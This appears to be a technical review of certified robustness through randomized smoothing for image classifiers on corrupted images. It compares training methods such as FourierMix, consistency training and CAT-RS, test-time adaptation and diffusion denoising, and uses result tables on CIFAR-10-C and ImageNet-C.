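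*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), by three of the critics of ACR, shows that the noise level giving the largest radius varies widely from image to image, and that no single level does well at both small and large radii. The critique recommends reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. That is a fair way to compare training methods, but the results describe several models, and someone who deploys one model at σ = 0.25 gets only that model's certified accuracy at each radius.

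The noise level σ that works best on clean images may not work best on corrupted ones, such as foggy images, so models should be compared at the same σ on both kinds of image, or at one radius chosen in advance.

### What a usable report of results contains

A reader needs the following to judge whether one model is more robust than another on corrupted images:

- The training settings, the noise level and all preprocessing, including normalization and clipping, with a link to the trained network if possible.
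- The number of noisy copies, the error rate α, and whether the radius comes from the standard formula or from the runner-up version that Delattre and colleagues use.
- A list of the photographs tested, which should be the same for every model, every corruption and the clean baseline.
- Accuracy, ACR and certified accuracy at a few radii for each corruption and severity. The worst corruption should appear next to the mACR.
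- An error estimate for the difference between models. To calculate it, the evaluator can resample the photographs at random many times, keeping all 75 corrupted versions of each one together.
- For each image, the number of votes for the guessed class and whether that class was correct. From this one file, anyone can work out the distribution of p_A, estimate the ACR for a different number of copies, or compare a new model on the same photographs.

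## Which training methods keep certified radii large on corrupted images?

Most of the measured improvement comes from consistency training, which penalises a network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. Jiachen Sun and colleagues found in 2022 that adding it to ordinary Gaussian training raised the mACR from 0.363 to 0.439 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.256 to 0.395 on ImageNet-C. Their own method, FourierMix, added another 0.021 on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.004 on ImageNet-C.

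### Training for larger radii

Gaussian augmentation adds fresh noise to each training image and teaches the network to give the image's usual label anyway. It minimises the average of

−log F_y(x + δ), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

and F_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The other methods all build on this one.

SmoothAdv, introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combines the noise with adversarial training. It averages F_y over M noisy copies of a training image and searches for the small change to the image that lowers this average most:

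x* = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises −log[(1/M) Σ F_y(x′ + δᵢ)]

The network then trains on noisy copies of x*.

MACER includes the certified radius in its training objective, without using adversarial attacks. Because vote counts change in jumps and so provide no usable gradient, MACER maximizes a smooth approximation of the radius.

Consistency training adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between noisy copies of an image. Sun and colleagues call it JSD, after the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the predictions and measures how far each lies from that average. If the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, and we treat all other classes as one, the divergence is about 0.10. If it gave 0.7 on both, the divergence would be zero. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so training still needs the ordinary classification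 loss to make the predictions accurate.

Consistency training does well on CIFAR-10-C in both papers that tested it. In Sun and colleagues' results, it has a higher mACR than both MACER and SmoothAdv. In Jeong and colleagues' results, it beats MACER and comes within 0.003 of SmoothAdv.

### FourierMix

FourierMix is meant to correct the frequency bias that comes from training on Gaussian noise. It changes each spatial frequency in a training image in proportion to that frequency's strength in the image.

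1. Take the Fourier transform, which gives every wave in the image an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes).
2. Multiply the amplitudes by random factors between 1 − s and 1 + s, where s is one of five settings from 0.2 to 0.6.
3. Add a random angle to each phase. The limit on this angle ranges from 15° to 45° on CIFAR and from 45° to 135° on ImageNet.
4. Transform the result back into pixels.
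5. Blend it, in random proportions, with a copy of the original that has undergone a random affine transformation, such as a rotation or a shift.
6. Do this several times, average the blends with random weights, and mix the average with the original image.

Changes to the phases are limited because the phases carry most of what makes a picture recognisable. A 45° change moves a wave's stripes by an eighth of a cycle, which is two pixels if the stripes repeat every 16 pixels. Sun and colleagues allow larger changes on ImageNet because high-resolution images tolerate them better.

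FourierMix takes its mixing scheme from AugMix and adds control over frequency. FACT swaps amplitudes between training images without this control. In a direct test with JSD, its mACR on CIFAR-10-C was 0.410, compared with 0.444 for FourierMix and 0.439 for Gaussian training, so using Fourier transforms is not enough by itself to improve on Gaussian training.

Even the best FourierMix model on CIFAR-10 keeps only 41% of its clean ACR under reduced contrast. One reason may be that FourierMix doesn't imitate this corruption very closely. Reducing contrast multiplies every amplitude by the same factor below 1, whereas FourierMix draws factors around 1, so increases and decreases should roughly balance.

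### The hierarchical consistency loss

Sun and colleagues combine FourierMix with a loss that they call hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR). It uses three versions of each training image, the original and two made by FourierMix, and adds Gaussian noise to each version twice. The network therefore makes six predictions, and HCR penalises disagreement at two levels:

L_HCR = average over versions j of [λ·KL(P_j ‖ P) + η·(average over noise draws i of KL(P_ij ‖ P_j))]

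Here P_ij is the prediction on version j with noise draw i, P_j is the average for that version, and P is the average of all six. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The λ term pulls the predictions on the three versions towards each other, and the η term does the same for the two noisy copies of each version. On CIFAR-10, λ is 40 and η is 10.

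The classification loss uses only noisy copies of the original image. The agreement terms push the network to label the FourierMix versions the same way as the original.

Sun and colleagues trained every CIFAR model for 200 epochs, but FourierMix with HCR processes six inputs per training image, while plain Gaussian training processes one. The extra computation may account for some of the difference in their results.

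### How much does FourierMix add?

The results below use σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean ACR | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | ImageNet: clean ACR | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.314 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.393 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| AugMix + JSD | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.382 | 0.717 | 0.391 | 0.379 |
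| AugMix + HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.393 | 0.727 | 0.390 | 0.378 |
| FourierMix + JSD | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.397 | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.419 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.411 |

(JSD means slightly different things here. With Gaussian training it compares noisy copies of one image. With AugMix and FourierMix it compares the original with its altered versions, and only half of the training images have noise.)

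FourierMix with HCR has an mACR of 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.439 for Gaussian training with JSD. Both have a clean ACR of 0.535 on CIFAR-10, so the difference doesn't come from a stronger clean model. FourierMix with HCR keeps 86% of its clean ACR on the corrupted images, compared with 82% for Gaussian training with JSD. It also has a higher ACR on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and on all ten in CIFAR-10-C-bar.

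The gain is mostly on low-frequency corruptions, where FourierMix should help. FourierMix with HCR averages 0.384 on this group against 0.346, while the two models are level on the high-frequency group (0.521 and 0.520). The largest increase is on frost, from 0.378 to 0.432. The radius also rises from 0.235 to 0.275 on fog and from 0.185 to 0.220 on contrast. These improvements are worthwhile, but fog and contrast still reduce the clean radius by about half or more.

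FourierMix with HCR improves on Gaussian training by 26.7% on CIFAR-10-C, as Sun and colleagues report, but Gaussian training with JSD already improves on it by 21%. Similarly, on CIFAR-100-C, JSD raises the mACR from 0.169 to 0.232, and FourierMix with HCR raises it to 0.261.

On ImageNet-C, consistency training provides 97% of the gain. The paper reports that FourierMix improves on Gaussian training by 55.9%, but JSD without FourierMix improves on it by 54.3%. The model trained with Gaussian noise and JSD keeps 54% of its clean ACR, and the model trained with FourierMix and JSD keeps 53%. HCR makes no difference on ImageNet either. Sun and colleagues suggest that HCR, as a stricter penalty, trades accuracy against radius and leaves the ACR about the same.

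FourierMix still changes which ImageNet corruptions do the damage:

| ImageNet-C corruption | Gaussian | Gaussian + JSD | FourierMix + JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Contrast | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| Frost | 0.170 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.515 |
| JPEG compression | 0.507 | 0.702 | 0.694 |

Consistency training raises the mACR by more than half but doesn't change the fog score. FourierMix triples the fog score to 0.041, which is still only about 5% of the model's clean ACR, and AugMix with JSD gets the same score. None of these models is good enough for someone who needs certified predictions in fog.

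### New corruptions, or familiar ones?

With JSD, FourierMix has a higher mACR than Gaussian training on ImageNet-C-bar (0.413 against 0.395), but all of this lead comes from two of the ten corruptions, brown noise and plasma noise. FourierMix's ACR is 0.544 on brown noise, against 0.395 for Gaussian training, and 0.227 on plasma noise, against 0.113. Over the other eight corruptions, FourierMix averages 0.421 and Gaussian training 0.430.

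Brown noise is concentrated at low frequencies, much like the power in a photograph. FourierMix makes random changes in proportion to that power, so its training images may contain similar noise. Mintun and colleagues had already found that networks handle a corruption better when their training included changes resembling it. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, since the average certified radius on brown noise rises only from 0.303 to 0.317 on the CIFAR-10 version, where FourierMix changes the phases less.

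A single corruption can also make a method look worse than it is. AutoAugment without JSD has a higher mACR than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but a lower one on CIFAR-10-C-bar (0.304 against 0.314). The deficit on CIFAR-10-C-bar comes from the ripple corruption, where AutoAugment scores 0.248 and Gaussian training 0.365. Without ripple, their averages are 0.310 and 0.309, so the results are weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that AutoAugment overfits to the original corruptions.

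FourierMix with HCR beats AugMix with HCR by 11.8% for CIFAR-10 and 16.0% for CIFAR-100 on the frequency-based test sets that Sun and colleagues built. They point out that the test noise and the changes FourierMix makes to training images use different formulas and look different. But both alter images by frequency and come from the same group, so results on corruptions designed by others are stronger evidence.

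### CAT-RS

Jeong and colleagues proposed confidence-aware training (CAT-RS), which treats easy and difficult images differently. Some noisy copies of a difficult image are so degraded that a network can learn their labels only by memorising the noise. With an easy image, the network classifies nearly every noisy copy correctly, so training seldom includes a difficult one.

CAT-RS draws four noisy copies of each training image and uses the share that the network classifies correctly, p, as its estimate of confidence. It then draws K from a binomial distribution with four trials and success probability p. The network trains only on the K copies with the smallest losses, but always on at least one.

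If K is four, CAT-RS also searches near each copy's noise for the pattern that pushes the prediction furthest from a target, and trains on the worst of these patterns. The target is the smoothed prediction of a network trained earlier with Gaussian noise. Unlike SmoothAdv, which changes the image in its search, CAT-RS changes the noise.

For an image with three correct copies out of four, p is 0.75 and K averages three, so training typically leaves out the hardest copy. The image gets the harder task only when K is four, which happens with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, while an image with four correct copies always gets it.

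Jeong and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10-C at σ = 0.25, with 100 images per corruption and severity:

| Training | Clean ACR | mACR | Retained | Correct on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 0.343 | 81% | 64.4% |
| Stability | 0.420 | 0.302 | 72% | 60.7% |
| MACER | 0.531 | 0.409 | 77% | 68.8% |
| Consistency | 0.552 | 0.444 | 80% | 65.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 | 0.446 | 81% | 67.7% |
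| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.447 | 82% | 63.7% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.475 | 85% | 70.1% |

(Stability training pulls the prediction on a noisy image towards the prediction on the clean one. SmoothMix trains on blends of clean and attacked images.)

CAT-RS has the highest or joint-highest ACR on every corruption; for example, it ties with SmoothAdv on frost and contrast. Its mACR is 38% higher than with Gaussian training and its clean ACR is 33% higher, so most of the improvement comes from a general increase in radius. The fraction of clean ACR retained under corruption still rises from 81% to 85%. This is close to the 86% retained by FourierMix with HCR, even though CAT-RS adds only noise to its training images. The two methods also retain about the same share under fog (52% for CAT-RS) and reduced contrast (41%).

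Those figures come from different networks and different samples of images, so they don't show which method is better. Searches found no direct comparison, though one would be easy to run. They also found no attempt to combine the methods, which would be easy because FourierMix changes the training images and CAT-RS changes how the network learns from noisy copies of them.

Jeong and colleagues credit the result to treating easy and difficult images differently, because SmoothAdv also searches for hard cases but does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. This is plausible, but the main experiments that vary parts of CAT-RS use clean images, so they don't show which part helps on corrupted ones.

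### Adapting the network during testing

Another approach adjusts the network when it receives corrupted images, without changing how it was trained. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values using averages from the training data. These averages are different for foggy images, so a simple remedy is to recalculate them on those images. TENT also adjusts the layers' learned settings to make the network's predictions more confident.

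Sun and colleagues tested recalculated averages and TENT on their Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 model. Recalculating the averages lowered the mACR from 0.363 to 0.356, and TENT lowered it to 0.357. Neither method raised the ACR on any of the fifteen corruptions.

The certificate restricts which adaptation methods can be used, because its proof compares how one fixed base classifier classifies the noisy copies of two nearby images. If the network adapts to each image, an attacker who changes the image also changes the network, so the votes on the original image no longer bound the altered network's predictions. Adapting on a batch of noisy copies also lets each copy influence the votes on the others, but the statistical bound assumes independent votes.

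Sun and colleagues adapted the network once for each corruption, using 500 of the 10,000 corrupted images, and froze it before certification. The certificates are valid for the frozen network, but an attacker who could tamper with the 500 images could influence the adaptation. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small sample. Adapting the network on several thousand images would test this.

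Choosing the noise level separately for each image creates a similar difficulty, because an attack could change the choice. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) avoids this with a cascade of smoothed classifiers, ordered from most noise to least. The cascade uses the first classifier's prediction only if its top-class probability is above one half. Otherwise it moves on to the next classifier.

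The cascade's certificate must guarantee that the classifier that answered keeps its answer and that no earlier classifier returns a different class. Suppose the classifier at σ = 1 abstains, giving at most 30% of its votes to any class other than "ship", and the classifier at σ = 0.5 then answers "ship" with probability 0.9. The first condition holds up to a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 and the second up to 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

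On clean CIFAR-10 images, a cascade with noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 had an ACR of 0.645, compared with 0.577 for its σ = 1 classifier alone. The cascade classified 79.6% of images correctly without abstaining, compared with 52.6% for the single classifier. Cascades could also help with corrupted images that are unrecognisable under heavy noise, but no published certified radii for cascades on corrupted sets were found.

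### Denoising before classification

Jeong and Shin's cascade uses diffusion-denoised smoothing, which Nicholas Carlini and others proposed in 2022. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many different strengths, cleans the noisy copies of an image, and an ordinary pretrained network classifies them. The usual radius formula applies because the diffusion model and the network together count as the base classifier.

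During its training, a diffusion model sees mixtures of an image x and standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε

where a falls as the step number t increases. For smoothing, the evaluator picks the step at which √((1 − a)/a) equals σ, rescales the noisy copy by √a, and has the model estimate the noise. Subtracting the estimate ε̂ and undoing the rescaling gives

cleaned copy = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

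A perfect estimate would recover the original image, but in practice there is always some error, which the formula multiplies by σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports that the distance between 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and their cleaned copies grew with the noise level. This mismatch is the covariate shift in the title.

Fine-tuning the network on cleaned copies reduces the problem. The method in the 2025 paper also adjusts the noise, usually in one step, to make the cleaned copy harder to classify, then fine-tunes the network on the result.

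### Current results on clean images

These are certified accuracies on clean ImageNet images, with the best noise level at each radius:

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, pretrained network | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, fine-tuned on cleaned copies | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on hard cleaned copies (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

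The 2025 paper describes its results as state of the art. Its ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The one-point lead at radius 2 is therefore too small to be evidence of an improvement. Much of the progress since 2019 probably comes from bigger models. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million, whereas the 2019 results used a ResNet-50.

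On CIFAR-10, the same method certifies 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1. SmoothAdv still certifies more images at small radii, with 74.9% against 69.6% at radius 0.25.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia et al., 2026) combines random noise inside the network with layers that limit how fast its outputs can change. No output can change by more than twice the distance the image moves, so the gap between the top two outputs shrinks by at most four times that distance. The certified radius is therefore a quarter of the gap. Since this radius doesn't come from counting votes, the usual ceiling of 3.81σ doesn't apply.

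Dhar and colleagues report certifying 53.9% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1, with σ = 0.5. Their baseline figures for plain smoothing seem to be in the wrong columns, which makes their method look better than it should. They list 36.8% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1, but Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at radius 1 for the same noise level.

*CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods for deterministic certificates under equal conditions. The claimed advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones had properly tuned settings and a fair training schedule. The same could happen to some of the gains on corrupted images, which come from two papers with different training set-ups. *CTBENCH* also concludes that certified training could improve performance on images unlike the training data. But CROWN-IBP, the deterministic method that Sun and colleagues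 tested, lost about as large a share of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as smoothing did.

### Newer systems on corrupted images

Searches up to October 2026 found no reported average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C for diffusion-denoised smoothing or the 2026 hybrid. The closest evidence comes from Jeong and Shin, who report ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a diffusion denoiser and a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images.

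| CIFAR-10-C corruption | Classifier alone | With smoothing and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| JPEG compression | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Frost | 96.0% | 83.6% |
| Fog | 97.0% | 78.9% |
| Contrast | 97.5% | 75.7% |
| All fifteen | 93.4% | 84.9% |

Fog and reduced contrast are among the easiest corruptions for the classifier alone, but the two hardest when smoothing and denoising come before it. The true effect is probably larger than the table suggests, because Jeong and Shin used the answer of the classifier alone whenever the smoothed classifier abstained. So a strong pretrained network doesn't remove the weakness that Sun and colleagues found in older models. The results do not show how much the certified radii shrink.

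An older defence that denoises images had a similar problem. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) reports that denoising at σ = 0.25 raised accuracy on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C from 42.4% to 84.7%, but lowered it on the weather corruptions from 86.2% to 78.0%. The paper certified 100 clean images and no corrupted ones.

Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the denoiser to reduce confident mistakes, such as turning a noisy object into a different one that suits the background. At σ = 0.5, this raised the clean ACR from 0.646 to 0.664, but accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 84.9% to 84.2%. For these systems too, a larger clean radius does not guarantee better results on corrupted images.

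Computing time is one obstacle to measuring the radii. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, Jeong and Shin took about 10 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image on one Nvidia A100 and about five minutes to certify an ImageNet image on eight older V100s. At those speeds, certifying as many images as Sun and colleagues did would take a little over four days for CIFAR-10-C and about three months for ImageNet-C. Using the usual 100,000 copies per image would take ten times as long.
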